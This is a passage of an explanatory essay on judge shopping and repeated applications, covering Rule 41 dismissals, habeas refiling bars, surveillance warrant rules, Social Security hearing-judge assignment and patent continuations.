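Eagan and Doss (2023), in *Respondents' Post-Hearing Brief*, argued that Rule 41 restricts when a plaintiff may dismiss a case, but not the reasons for doing so. Good precedent supported them. In *Wolters Kluwer* (2009), a trial judge in New York had sanctioned lawyers for dismissing a suit and refiling it in Massachusetts to judge-shop. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that they could dismiss "for any reason", including to get away from the judge. The Eighth Circuit reversed similar sanctions in 2017. A 1975 decision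 that still binds courts in Alabama had applied the rule as written, despite the defendants' warning that this would let a litigant choose a "friendly judge".

Burke held that Rule 41 doesn't permit judge shopping and that an Eleventh Circuit precedent, *In re BellSouth* (2003), controlled the case. In *BellSouth*, a company was accused of hiring a judge's relative as its lawyer to force the judge off the case. The Eleventh Circuit treated schemes to interfere with the assignment of judges as a threat to the administration of justice. But the company had no rule like Rule 41 to rely on. The lawyers seem to have the better argument on whether the dismissal itself was allowed, but it is less clear that the rule also protects a plan to use dismissal to get around random assignment.

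Eagan and Doss also said that *Ladinsky* appeared to have been reassigned outside the random draw. In their experience, when a judge couldn't continue, the clerk drew a new one, and when two cases were similar, the judge with the earlier case took both. Axon's transfer followed neither practice, and the brief order didn't mention the criminal trial. One colleague testified that it looked as if Burke was "trying to grab the case".

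This explains why the lawyers were suspicious, but Burke had drawn *Walker* at random, and one of the two cases had to change judges for a single judge to hear both. That same afternoon the lawyers had been willing to let *Walker* move from Burke to Axon, which would also have taken a case from its randomly drawn judge, but they objected when the transfer went the other way. Their testimony about how the two judges might rule makes it hard to believe that procedure was their only concern, though it may well have been one of several.

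The three lawyers appealed. In July 2025 they called the process that led to the sanctions "so extraordinary as to approach unprecedented", according to Law360's running list of the filings, *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*. Seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law doesn't forbid judge shopping. *Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told* (Boysen, 2025) reports that the judges behind the sanctions defended them in the appeal and rejected the claim that the lawyers only wanted a randomly assigned judge. In the list's latest entry, from January 30, 2026, two of the lawyers accuse the judges of trying to "rewrite" the federal rules. The list shows no decision from the Eleventh Circuit.

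The Eleventh Circuit has since considered sanctions in another case that ended with a Rule 41 notice, *Trump v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026). In September, it refused to pause sanctions on President Trump, his co-plaintiffs and two of their lawyers while they appealed. The trial judge had imposed the sanctions for bringing a collusive suit, so the ruling doesn't settle whether lawyers may dismiss a case to avoid a judge.

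Eagan and Doss suggested the milder remedy of sending the refiled case back to the original judge. The Middle District had already done this in April 2022, which removed any benefit from refiling. Courts can reassign cases this way without deciding what the lawyers intended. But someone has to notice that the new case is a version of the old one, which is harder when the plaintiffs and the district have changed. Noticing was easier than usual in Alabama because the lawyers had told two newspapers what they were going to do.

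### Filing many suits and keeping one

A lawyer can also file several complaints at once and keep only the one assigned to a preferred judge. In *In re Fieger* (1999), the Sixth Circuit upheld discipline against a lawyer who had filed thirteen complaints in the same federal district court and then dismissed all but one. The lawyer told the media that this was a way to select the judge.

In a court with fifteen judges, a randomly assigned suit has a 6.7% chance of reaching one particular judge. If a lawyer files thirteen separately assigned suits, the chance that at least one reaches that judge is about 59%. If any of three judges would do, the chance is about 94.5%. The extra suits cost little beyond the filing fees, and the lawyer can file them all without waiting to see which judge is assigned to each.

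The court's local rule against this required lawyers to mark related cases so that the court could recognize them. The lawyer in *Fieger* marked none of the thirteen. When a court sends related suits to one judge, filing thirteen of them gives a lawyer only one chance at a favorable judge. The *Walker* team marked its suit as related to a closed case, hoping to get the judge who had decided it. A court that relies on lawyers to identify related cases therefore needs to check the cases they mark and look for related cases they don't.

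Eagan and Doss point out that the lawyer in *Fieger* challenged the disciplinary procedure, so the Sixth Circuit didn't decide whether Rule 41 protected the dismissals. They also cite *Hernandez v. City of El Monte* (1998), a Ninth Circuit case in which a local rule expressly banned dismissing a case and refiling it to get another judge. A trial judge threw out the second suit for judge shopping, and the Ninth Circuit reversed, partly because the defendants hadn't been harmed. When a court throws out a suit, clients can lose their claim because of something their lawyer did, whereas discipline falls on the lawyer.

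### Taking a habeas application from judge to judge

The lawyers in Alabama and in *Fieger* gave up their unwanted judges before getting a ruling. After a court has decided an ordinary civil claim on its merits, the losing side generally can't bring the same claim against the same opponent again. This doctrine, res judicata, is the most general bar on refiling. For centuries it didn't cover habeas corpus applications, in which a prisoner asks a court to make the jailer justify the detention. The courts didn't treat a refusal as a final judgment, and an English prisoner held on a criminal matter couldn't appeal it.

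Until the 1870s England had several superior courts, and a prisoner refused release by one could apply to another. In *Ex parte Partington* (1845), Baron Parke accepted that a prisoner was entitled to each court's opinion on the imprisonment. After Parliament merged these courts into a single High Court with several divisions, many lawyers came to believe that a prisoner could apply to each of its judges in turn. Lord Halsbury described the old practice in similar terms in *Cox v Hakes* (1890).

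The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, endorsed this view in *Eshugbayi Eleko v Government of Nigeria* (1928), a case about a Lagos chief whom the colonial government had deported. It held that each judge had to consider the application on its merits even if another judge had already refused it. If a prisoner had an independent 2% chance of release with each of thirty judges, the chance that at least one would release him would be about 45%.

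In the late 1950s, a prisoner named Hastings tested the belief that a prisoner who had been refused release could ask another judge. A Divisional Court, which is a panel of High Court judges, had refused to release him, so he applied to another panel in the same division. In *Re Hastings (No 2)*, the judges reviewed the old cases and found that prisoners had been entitled to go from court to court, but not from judge to judge within one court. Hastings then applied to a different division. That application failed too, in *Re Hastings (No 3)*, because the divisions were now all parts of one High Court and the first panel's decision counted as a decision of the whole court.

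Parliament soon put the bar into statute. Section 14(2) of the Administration of Justice Act 1960 forbids a second habeas application on the same grounds, whether to the same judge or to another, "unless fresh evidence is adduced in support of the application". In *Re Tarling* (1979), the court read "fresh evidence" to mean evidence that the applicant couldn't reasonably have been expected to produce the first time. It also expected applicants to put forward their whole case at the start, so a prisoner can't safely hold back a ground for a second attempt.

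The 1960 Act ended prisoners' chance to try one judge after another, but section 15 let them appeal against a refusal in criminal cases. As originally enacted, section 14 also allowed a single judge to order a release in a criminal case, while only a Divisional Court could refuse one.

### The stricter American limits

American judges also used to consider repeated habeas applications afresh. In *Salinger v. Loisel* (1924), the Supreme Court held that an earlier refusal didn't bind the next judge, but that the judge could give it weight, particularly since prisoners could now appeal a refusal. Congress replaced most of this discretion with fixed rules in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996.

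Under 28 U.S.C. § 2244(b), a court must dismiss any claim that a state prisoner already raised in an earlier federal habeas application. Unlike in England, fresh evidence doesn't revive the old claim. A claim that the prisoner didn't raise before can go ahead only if it relies on a new rule of constitutional law that the Supreme Court has made retroactive, or on facts that the prisoner couldn't have discovered earlier through due diligence. Those facts must also show by clear and convincing evidence that, but for a constitutional error, no reasonable factfinder would have found the prisoner guilty.

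Before the prisoner can take even a qualifying claim to a trial judge, a panel of three appeals judges must decide whether the application appears to meet the test. If the panel refuses, the prisoner can't appeal, ask for a rehearing or petition the Supreme Court to review the decision. The prisoner therefore can't shop for a trial judge who takes a generous view of the test.

Much then depends on what counts as a second application. Under *Slack v. McDaniel* (2000), an application doesn't count as the first if a court dismissed it because the prisoner hadn't yet gone through the state courts. Under *Magwood v. Patterson* (2010), a prisoner who is resentenced can challenge the new judgment, and an application against the old one doesn't count as the first. In both situations, the court hasn't yet ruled on the merits of a challenge to the judgment at issue.

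*Rivers v. Guerrero* (2025) shows how strictly courts can count applications. Danny Rivers, a Texas prisoner, obtained his former lawyer's file only after a trial judge had rejected his first application, and found material in it that he believed helped his case. His appeal was still pending, so he argued that the new filing should count as part of the first application. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that once the trial judge has entered a final judgment, a new filing generally has to meet the test for second applications.

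### Orders sought without the other side present

In an ordinary lawsuit, the opponent has good reason to tell a judge that another judge has already refused the same request. Nobody does this when investigators ask a judge for permission to listen to someone's calls, because the target isn't told. The judge may know only what the applicant discloses, so American law imposes extra duties on these applicants.

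Under 18 U.S.C. § 2518(1)(e), an application for a wiretap in a criminal investigation must include a "full and complete statement" of the facts about all earlier applications involving any of the same persons, facilities or places, and of what the judge did with each one. The duty covers applications to any judge, but only those known to the officials who authorize and make the new one. If those officials don't know that another office was refused permission to tap the same telephone, they don't have to disclose the refusal.

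Under the provision, a prosecutor refused by one judge can take the same evidence to another, provided the second judge learns of the refusal. How much this disclosure limits judge-shopping depends on how the second judge responds to it. If the judge ignores the refusal, the prosecutor gets a fresh chance of approval, and if the judge always follows it, applying again is pointless. A judge who reads the first judge's reasons and then re-examines the evidence falls between these extremes.

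The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 has a stricter rule for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. A special court of eleven judges handles the applications. Under 50 U.S.C. § 1803(a), none of them may hear "the same application" for electronic surveillance that another has already denied, except when the full court sits together. The judge who denies an application must immediately give written reasons. The government can take the case to a court of review, but it can't pick another of the eleven judges to reconsider it.

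The ban covers only the same application, and the section doesn't define "same". The ban doesn't expressly stop the government from changing the facts or narrowing the request and applying again. But 50 U.S.C. § 1804 requires the government to describe earlier applications involving the same persons, facilities or places, so the judge should at least learn if a similar request was refused.

The government can also revise a request before any judge formally refuses it. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 24.4% of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively after questions or action from the court. The government is in a sense asking repeatedly, but the same court sees each version and can push for a more limited or better-supported request. Because of these revisions, a low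 number of refusals is poor evidence that the judges approve whatever they receive.

### Which requests count as the same

A narrow definition of "the same request" is easy to evade. If the parties must be identical, a lawyer can find new plaintiffs, and if the documents must be identical, an applicant can reword them. A broad definition catches more of these attempts, but it also catches people with separate claims. The new plaintiffs in Alabama, for example, included parents and doctors with their own interest in challenging the law, whatever their lawyers' reasons for recruiting them.

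A broad definition is therefore safer when the consequence is mild. The wiretap statute can cover every earlier application about the same person because a match leads only to disclosure. Sending a related case to the same judge also does little harm if the match is mistaken. A rule that ends a person's claim needs a narrower definition, so the test in the English statute depends on the grounds of the application and allows for fresh evidence.

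### What the bars cost people who were wrongly refused

In the earlier example of 1,000 weak claims and 100 strong ones, the office refuses 950 weak claims and, by mistake, ten strong ones in the first round. If everyone refused may try once more, it approves about nine of the ten strong claims and 47 or 48 of the weak ones. If it requires fresh evidence for the second try, and half of the people with strong claims and 2% of those with weak claims can supply it, the office approves four or five strong claims and about one weak one. The requirement prevents nearly all the additional wrong approvals, but it also leaves in place about half of the wrongful refusals that an unrestricted second try would correct.

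An exception for new evidence mainly leaves out people whose evidence was complete the first time. A prisoner who lacked a document may find it later and qualify, but one who lost because the judge misread the document, or because the case was close, has nothing new to offer. These people need an appeal, so how well a bar on refiling treats them depends largely on how easily they can get one. The English statute that barred refiling also created an appeal. An American state prisoner who loses a first federal habeas case needs permission to appeal, which requires a substantial showing that the state denied a constitutional right.

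A bar on refiling also makes mistakes in the first application harder to correct. The US Constitution doesn't guarantee a lawyer for habeas proceedings, so many prisoners write the application themselves. If they leave out a claim they could have found with more effort, they will usually lose it for good. The government's lawyers in the foreign-intelligence court make applications regularly and can appeal a refusal, so a ban on going to another judge harms them much less.

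## Disability claimants who avoid strict hearing judges

People refused US disability benefits can appeal several times, and at one stage the outcome depends heavily on which judge they get. The Social Security Administration runs two programs that pay people who are too disabled to work, one that insures workers and one that supports people with very little money.

An applicant who is denied can ask for reconsideration by someone who took no part in the first decision. After a second denial, the applicant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but must decide cases free of pressure from it. The agency's Appeals Council can review the judge's decision, and after that the applicant can sue in federal court.

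The chief judge of each hearing office generally assigns cases to judges by rotation, starting with the oldest requests, according to the Social Security Administration's *Assignment of Service Area Cases to Administrative Law Judges*. Rotation has the same effect as random assignment if neither the claimant nor the judge can influence whose turn comes next.

### How much the judges differ

A judge's allowance rate is the share of decisions that grant benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in fiscal year 2023. They granted benefits in 57% of their decisions on average, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. In 2010, rates ranged from 9% to 100%. The number of judges with rates above 70% fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023.

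In Chronicle Legal's *Official SSA Data*, a vendor's tabulation of the agency's files, the average approval rate for the 12 months to July 2026 was 57.6%, and judges' rates ranged from 8.6% to 98.2%. Of 1,000 judges, 281 were below 50% and 208 were above 70%. These figures include judges with as few as 100 decisions, so the slightly higher maximum doesn't show that judges' rates have moved further apart.

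Some of this spread comes from differences between the claims. To allow for this, GAO, the audit agency of Congress, used data from 2007 to 2015 to estimate how different judges would decide a typical claim. The chance of success still varied by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the top of the range and one near the bottom.

Allowance rates can also differ widely between judges in the same office. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found one office where a judge had a 91% allowance rate and another had 21%. When its auditors asked 27 hearing-office employees why rates vary, 12 answered that judges can interpret the same evidence differently. Others mentioned access to health care, which affects how much medical evidence claimants have, and the kinds of injury common in local industries. Those regional factors can't explain much of a 70-point gap between two judges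 whose cases come from the same area.

The Inspector General stresses that an unusual allowance rate doesn't prove that a judge's decisions are wrong. Its auditors examined the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest, and the Appeals Council had agreed with most of them in over 70% of the decisions it reviewed. But the Council checks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error. In a close case, both a grant and a refusal could pass that test, so the Council can agree with two judges who would decide the same claim differently.

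Claimants and their lawyers can look up these records in the Social Security Administration's *Public Data Files*, which include every judge's decisions, most recently for the year to September 25, 2026.

### Two ways to get a different judge

Since 2003, the agency has held some hearings by video. The claimant goes to a nearby office, and the agency can assign the case to a judge elsewhere who has time for it. Before 2014, claimants learned that their hearing would be by video when they received its date, and they could refuse video at any time up to the hearing. If they refused, the agency rescheduled the hearing in person, possibly with a different judge.

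The Social Security Administration's *Changes to Scheduling and Appearing at Hearings* (2014) reported that some people refused video hearings after learning that the assigned judge had a low allowance rate. The agency didn't count these refusals in the document, and claimants can have other reasons to want to meet a judge in person. But it said that efforts to undermine the random assignment of judges had "generally been successful".

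The other route was to report a move closer to another hearing office, which could get the case transferred there. The agency knew of situations in which a representative (a lawyer or other person who presents the claim) told claimants who hadn't moved to report a new address, so that the case would go to an office with higher allowance rates. It pursued sanctions against one representative for misrepresenting facts to get transfers.

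A transfer can improve a claimant's chance of approval even if the claimant doesn't know which judge will hear the case. Among the offices that the Inspector General lists for 2023, average allowance rates ranged from 42% in Orland Park, Illinois, to 69% in Sacramento. Part of that difference reflects the claims each office receives, so a claimant who moved between them wouldn't gain the full 27 percentage points.

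Both tactics also delayed other claimants. When someone refused video less than 20 days before a hearing, the agency often couldn't give the slot to anyone else.

### Hiding the judge's name

In December 2011 the agency stopped putting the judge's name in the notices it sent before hearings. It went back to naming the judge in the notice of hearing on April 20, 2013, according to a footnote in the Federal Register (2013). The footnote doesn't explain why.

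Claimants who didn't know the judge's name couldn't look up the judge's allowance rate, so they had no basis for avoiding that judge. But they could still refuse video at the last minute and waste a hearing slot, or report a move to an area whose hearing office had a higher average allowance rate.

The policy also made it harder for representatives to prepare for hearings. Judges differ somewhat in how they manage cases, and some ask for a written brief beforehand. A representative who doesn't know the judge's name can't find out what that judge usually wants.

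### Making claimants choose before the draw

The 2014 rule instead let claimants learn the judge's name only after they had decided about video. The agency now sends a notice before it schedules the hearing, and the claimant has 30 days to object in writing to a video hearing. The notice of hearing, which gives the judge's name, comes later.

A claimant's odds can depend on whether they choose before or after the judge is drawn, as the Inspector General's pair of judges illustrates. Suppose an office has only those two judges, each equally likely to get the case, and a claimant has a 91% chance of winning with one and a 21% chance with the other. The claimant's overall chance is 56%. If the claimant can see the judge's name and reject the strict judge once, sending the case back for another draw, the chance rises to 73.5%. If the claimant has to accept or refuse video before the draw, and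 the same two judges handle both kinds of hearing, the chance is 56% either way.

A claimant who wants to meet the judge in person can still refuse video, but can't use the refusal to react to a particular judge. The same principle applies to any choice that an institution wants to offer for its own sake, such as a date or location. If applicants choose before they know who will decide, they can't use the choice to reject a decision-maker.

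This works less well if the options lead to different groups of judges. In 2014 the agency had five National Hearing Centers that held hearings only by video. Even without knowing the judge's name, a claimant could improve their odds by accepting video and hoping for a judge from elsewhere if their local judges were unusually strict, or by refusing video if their local judges were generous.

The rule also closed some other gaps. A claimant can object late only with good cause, such as a serious illness. If a judge agrees to change the time or place of a hearing, the case normally stays with that judge. Claimants who move must prove it, and the agency can then give them a video hearing even if they had already refused one, which lets the original judge keep the case.

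Many claimants refused video even when they had to decide early. *Many Opting Out Of Video Hearings* (Social Security News, 2015) cites an organization of claimants' representatives that counted over 220,000 refusals in October and November 2014, more than one in five pending requests. About a third of claimants were refusing by the time of a 2018 proposal to end that right, according to the advocacy group Justice in Aging. People who choose before learning the judge's name can't be avoiding that judge, so most of these claimants probably preferred a hearing in person or a local judge. The numbers don't measure how much judge shopping the rule prevented.

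### Claimants' objections

Several commenters on the 2014 rule objected to its treatment of claimants who move. They pointed out that people often move because of financial hardship, and that someone who needed to see the judge in person still needs to after moving. The Social Security Administration agreed that most moves are legitimate and expected to use the exception infrequently. For example, it wouldn't expect a judge to apply it to someone who moved within the same office's area. But honest claimants still have to rely on the agency's discretion, because the rule applies to every change of residence.

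One representative worried about appearing before unfamiliar hearing offices. The agency replied that all offices follow the same national rules and that representatives would still get the judge's name and any special instructions in advance. Giving the name in advance has an advantage over hiding it because representatives have time to prepare.

Some commenters on a later rule went further and argued that claimants should have a local judge, who would know the area's health care and jobs. Local lawyers also know how local judges like to receive evidence and briefs, which can shorten hearings. The agency answered that claimants have no legal right to a local hearing. Knowing a judge's habits helps lawyers prepare, but it also helps them decide which judges to avoid, and a rule can't easily allow only the first use.

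The Social Security Administration's *Setting the Manner for the Appearance of Parties and Witnesses* (2018) proposed going further by letting the agency decide how each claimant would appear. This would have stopped claimants from refusing video hearings to change judges, but it would also have taken in-person hearings away from people with good reason to want them. In its final rule, the agency let claimants keep the right to refuse video hearings, citing the "overwhelming preference" of commenters.

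An early deadline is hardest on people who are difficult to reach. Between December 2020 and May 2023, a quarter of claimants didn't answer a form asking whether they would accept a hearing by telephone or online video. Commenters asked for more time for homeless claimants and others without a reliable phone or mailing address. The agency kept the 30-day deadline, with extensions for good cause, because later changes would disrupt hundreds of thousands of hearings a year.

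### The 2024 rule on hearing formats

During the pandemic, the Social Security Administration began holding hearings by telephone and online. Its *Setting the Manner of Appearance of Parties and Witnesses at Hearings* (2024) made both permanent. Claimants can now appear by telephone, by video from an agency office, by online video from home, or in person.

Under the rule, claimants mostly still have to choose a hearing format before a judge is assigned. The agency must still send a notice before it schedules the hearing, and claimants have 30 days to object to telephone hearings, video hearings at an office, or both. They also have 30 days to agree to an online video hearing, which the agency can't schedule without their consent.

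But a claimant may withdraw that consent at any time before the hearing starts, and by then the claimant knows who the judge is. Suppose a claimant objects to telephone and office video hearings but agrees to an online one, and the agency assigns a judge in another state. If the claimant then withdraws consent, only an in-person hearing is left. The agency says it can't transfer in-person cases to distant offices, so a local judge would probably have to take over.

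This would work only for some claimants. If a claimant hadn't objected to a phone hearing, the agency could have the same judge hold one. Withdrawing also delays the case, since the agency generally has to give at least 20 days' notice of the new hearing. The agency could prevent this kind of judge shopping by keeping the same judge after a withdrawal wherever possible.

The right to refuse office video matters less than it used to. From March 2022 until the Social Security Administration prepared the rule, about 70.5% of appearances were by telephone and 1.5% by office video. The share of claimants refusing office video fell from 17% in fiscal year 2023 to 4% in 2025, according to the agency's *Video Hearing (VH) Opt-Out Numbers and Rates for Hearing Requests Received*.

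### Whether offices really rotated cases

All these rules assume that offices follow the rotation. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Hearing Office Case Rotation Among Administrative Law Judges* (2013) tested this by looking for representatives who had at least 50 decisions in a year, half or more of them from one judge. In data from October 2010 to March 2012, it found 29 such representatives and 17 judges at 12 offices. The agency had more than 165 offices and about 1,500 judges, so concentration this extreme was uncommon. The test would miss milder concentration, such as a representative who should have had 11% of their cases with a judge but had 40%.

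Most of the problems arose at remote hearing sites, some hundreds of miles from the main office. Managers let judges choose which sites to visit, and some judges didn't want to travel. Managers had permanently stationed one judge in Midland, Texas, and that judge decided every case a certain representative had there. Managers said having one judge cover a distant site saved time and travel costs.

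By refusing a video hearing, a representative could keep a case with the judge who came in person. A manager in Billings, Montana, said some representatives may have done this because they knew which judge traveled to each site and how often each judge granted benefits. In fiscal year 2011, only 3% of hearings in the Billings office were by video, compared with about 20% nationally.

At the four offices with problems throughout the period, all but one of the judges involved had a higher allowance rate with these representatives than overall. The judges may have favored them, or the representatives may have chosen stronger cases or learned what the judge wanted to see. The SSA Office of the Inspector General doesn't determine which explanation is correct, but notes that better rotation would reduce concerns about fairness.

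An earlier audit found that the chief judge in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, hadn't followed the rotation policy for six years. Four representatives had more than half of their cases with that judge. By the auditors' test, five of the nine offices with problems in fiscal year 2011 no longer had them in early 2012. Their managers credited more video equipment, closer supervision, changes of judges and the reassignment of a remote site.

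### Applying again

A claimant who dislikes the assigned judge might also withdraw and start over, as the Alabama lawyers did. But under the Social Security Administration's manual, a claimant who withdraws after a judge has the case and later requests a hearing on a new application generally gets the same judge.

The manual's list of exceptions to rotation has no similar rule for a claimant whose claim a judge has denied. That person can file a new application and, if it is also denied at the first two stages, may get a different judge. An appeal is less likely to bring a new judge at first, because the Appeals Council generally sends a case back to the judge who decided it. A different judge normally takes over only after the Council sends the case back a second time.

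An earlier refusal limits what a new application can achieve. Under 20 CFR § 404.957, a judge can dismiss a hearing request if the agency has already made a final decision on the same facts and issues. A refusal becomes final if the claimant doesn't appeal in time, but it covers only the period the agency considered. Someone whose health has worsened since then can bring a new claim.

Workers whose disability insurance has run out are in a harder position. They must show that they became disabled while they were insured, and the earlier refusal may cover that whole period. If it does, they need the agency to reopen the old decision, which it can do within 12 months for any reason, or within four years for good cause, such as important new evidence.

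Courts differ on how much an earlier denial should count when a new claim covers a later period. In *Chavez v. Bowen* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that an earlier denial creates a presumption that the claimant still isn't disabled, which the claimant must overcome by showing changed circumstances. In *Earley v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2018), the Sixth Circuit allowed a fresh look at the later period.

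Under Social Security Ruling 11-1p, from July 2011, the agency normally won't accept a new application for the same type of benefit while it is still reviewing the first. A claimant who is denied therefore has to choose between appealing within the agency and reapplying. An appeal keeps the original application date, which can mean years of back payments, while a new application offers new reviewers.

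*The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2014) found that over 60% of people refused by a judge got benefits within ten years, by appealing or applying again. Many were older or sicker by then, and the agency's rules favor older applicants, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the refusals were mistakes.

These later successes reduce the long-run effect of which judge a claimant gets. If 60% of the people refused by each judge in the earlier example eventually succeed, about 96% of the generous judge's claimants end up with benefits, compared with 68% of the strict judge's. The gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 28, but the strict judge's claimants may have waited years longer for their money.

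## Patent applicants who file again after a rejection

Patent applicants in the United States can file again after a rejection as often as they like, but most go back to the same examiner, whereas disability claimants who apply again may get a different judge.

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, selling or using an invention for a limited time. The application describes the invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would cover. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) searches earlier patents and publications, called the prior art, then decides whether the claimed invention is new and more than an obvious step from what people already knew.

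### What a "final" rejection means

Examiners usually reject an application at first. The applicant then narrows the claims or disputes the examiner's reasons, and the examiner either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. Lemley and Sampat point out in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* that even a final rejection is "not really final". The applicant can still amend the claims, ask for an interview, appeal or restart the process.

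A rejected applicant can restart examination in two main ways. A request for continued examination reopens the same application for a fee. A continuation is a new application for the same invention that keeps the original filing date, so nothing published since then counts as prior art against it. An applicant can file a continuation while the original application, or another continuation of it, is still open.

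The USPTO can't end a patent application by rejecting it; the application ends only when the applicant abandons it or misses the deadline to respond. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, calculated that repeat filings of both kinds rose from 11% of applications in fiscal year 1980 to 40% in 2012.

### How much examiners differ

Lemley and Sampat followed 9,960 original applications from January 2001, leaving out continuations and other follow-on filings. By June 2008 the USPTO had granted 72% of them, applicants had abandoned 27%, and about 1% were still pending. Lemley and Sampat used staff directories to work out how long each of the 2,797 examiners had been in the job.

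Within the same technology group, examiners with at least five years' experience granted patents about 11 percentage points more often than those with a year or less. Among granted patents, the share approved without any rejection was 13 points higher for examiners with eight or more years' experience than for the newest examiners. The more experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents, which may mean they searched less.

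Senior examiners might have received better applications, so Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, which neither they nor the applicants could manipulate. Lemley and Sampat also looked at 2,761 applications that inventors had filed at both the American and European patent offices. For inventions that the European office patented, the American examiner's experience made no significant difference. For those it rejected, senior American examiners were more likely than junior ones to grant a patent. The choice of examiner therefore seems to matter most for weaker applications.

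Senior examiners may grant more patents because they have less time for each application, rather than because they have more experience. In *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, Frakes and Wasserman describe their own study of nearly 1.5 million applications, which tracked examiners through promotions. Promotion reduces the time an examiner has for each application, and examiners at the most senior grade in the study got about half as much time as junior ones. The same examiners granted more patents as their time decreased. An examiner must grant a patent unless they can give reasons for rejecting it, and finding those reasons takes time. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a junior one would reduce the grant rate by 20%.

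The same examiner's decisions can vary in predictable ways. An examiner who rejected an invention before a promotion might allow a similar one afterward, without having learned anything new about the technology.

A lenient examiner can also make the patent more valuable. In *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, Schuster (2023) measured how readily examiners reject applications as obvious or not new. Lenient examiners tended to grant broader patents, which owners were more willing to pay to keep in force and which moved share prices more. A lenient examiner can therefore raise both p, the chance of success, and V, the value of the patent, in the stopping condition pV > c.

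Schuster then applied the noise analysis that Kahneman and colleagues developed. Experienced examiners varied less than less experienced ones in how often they rejected applications for lack of novelty, but some evidence suggested that they varied more on obviousness. An examiner can often settle novelty by finding a document that already describes the invention. Obviousness requires more judgment, so it probably produces more close calls, and experience may only strengthen each examiner's habits.

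Schuster also found that strict examiners were more likely to reach the correct result, but "correct" here means matching the European office's decision. Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to use that standard because critics also accuse the European office of granting weak patents.

### What the allowance rate measures

In *The Real-Time View* (2026), the patent lawyer Dennis Crouch puts the recent allowance rate at 75%, based on the dates when patents issued and applicants abandoned their applications. Large companies succeeded twice as often in January 2026 as applicants who qualify for the deepest fee discounts, according to Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026). Large companies can better afford to persist, but they can also afford better lawyers and may file stronger applications.

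An allowance rate is also a poor guide to how many inventions eventually get a patent. Crouch, in *The Third Way*, cautions that this kind of analysis counts each application separately, even when several belong to one family. Suppose 100 inventors apply and the office grants 50 patents. The other 50 file continuations, and the office grants 25 of those. It has allowed half of the 150 applications, but three-quarters of the inventors have a patent. Frakes and Wasserman found published estimates of the grant rate ranging from below 50% to as high as 97%, partly because researchers treat continuations differently.

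### Writing claims for a particular group of examiners

The USPTO sends each application to an art unit, a group of roughly eight to fifteen examiners who specialize in one technology. Applicants can't pick their examiner, but how they describe the invention can affect which art unit receives the application. This is similar to choosing a court but not the judge.

Some inventions could plausibly go to more than one art unit, or group of examiners. A 2015 study by Vishnubhakat and Rai, as summarized by Frakes and Wasserman, compared an art unit for inventions that combine biology and computing with one for conventional software. In matched samples of about 60 applications each, the first unit rejected applications significantly more often. Vishnubhakat and Rai suggest that the examiners' training might explain the difference, but they couldn't establish the cause.

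An applicant with software for analyzing genes might therefore do better by emphasizing the software. But the claims determine what the patent covers, so wording them to reach a lenient group of examiners may leave out the most valuable use of the invention. A plaintiff can sue in a favorable district without giving up part of the lawsuit.

### Most continuations go back to the same examiner

Some applicants who file again may hope for a more lenient examiner, but only 27% of continuing applications went to a different examiner in the data on applications since late 2000 collected for *Continuing Patent Applications at the USPTO* (Righi, Cannito and Vladasel, 2023). Continuing applications include continuations, divisionals, which split off a separate invention, and applications that add new material.

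Staff turnover probably explains a good part of that 27%. Lemley and Sampat (2009) checked 1,637 applications in *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate*, an earlier version of their study, and found that the examiner had changed in just under 15% of them, even without a new filing. The replacements didn't differ significantly from the original examiners in the characteristics the study measured. A divisional application may also need an examiner from another field.

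In the earlier example of lenient and strict deciders, the chance of a yes after one refusal is about 25% from the same decider and 35% from a new one. If 27% of repeat applications reach a new decider, the average chance is 28%, only three points more than if they all went back to the same one. An applicant gains far more from changing the examiner's mind than from the possibility of getting a different examiner.

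Applicants who persist after a final rejection succeed fairly often. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, 26% of granted patents had first received a final rejection. If those rejections had ended the cases, about 53% of applications would have been granted instead of 72%. Some of these applicants would presumably have amended their claims sooner if they had known they couldn't continue, so the true effect of allowing more attempts is smaller than this difference.

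Many applicants who succeed after a rejection have changed their request. An applicant who narrows a claim to avoid an earlier patent may deserve a different answer, even from the same examiner. Refiling is then partly a negotiation, as when the foreign-intelligence court asks the government to revise a surveillance request.

Critics of the system say that applicants can also wear an examiner down. As Righi and colleagues explain the argument, an examiner can close a persistent applicant's case for good only by allowing it. Examiners' pay and promotion depend on credits, which they earn for a first response to an application and for closing it, but not for issuing a final rejection. They spend an average of only 18 hours on an application over several years, so an examiner may resist the tenth argument about the same claim less than the first.

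### Continuations usually follow a yes

Righi and colleagues studied about 4.6 million original applications and found that filings of continuing applications jumped after the examiner agreed to grant the patent, but were only weakly associated with rejections. In USPTO figures, about 80% of continuations have a parent application that became a patent. These findings suggest that applicants don't use continuations mainly as second chances after a rejection.

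Some applicants accept the patent they have won and file a continuation to ask for more. They risk little, because a rejected continuation generally leaves the first patent in place. Requests for continued examination are much closer to a second try, since applicants use them almost exclusively when the examiner has rejected everything they asked for. From 2000 onward, these requests made up close to three-quarters of the repeat filings that Frakes and Wasserman studied.

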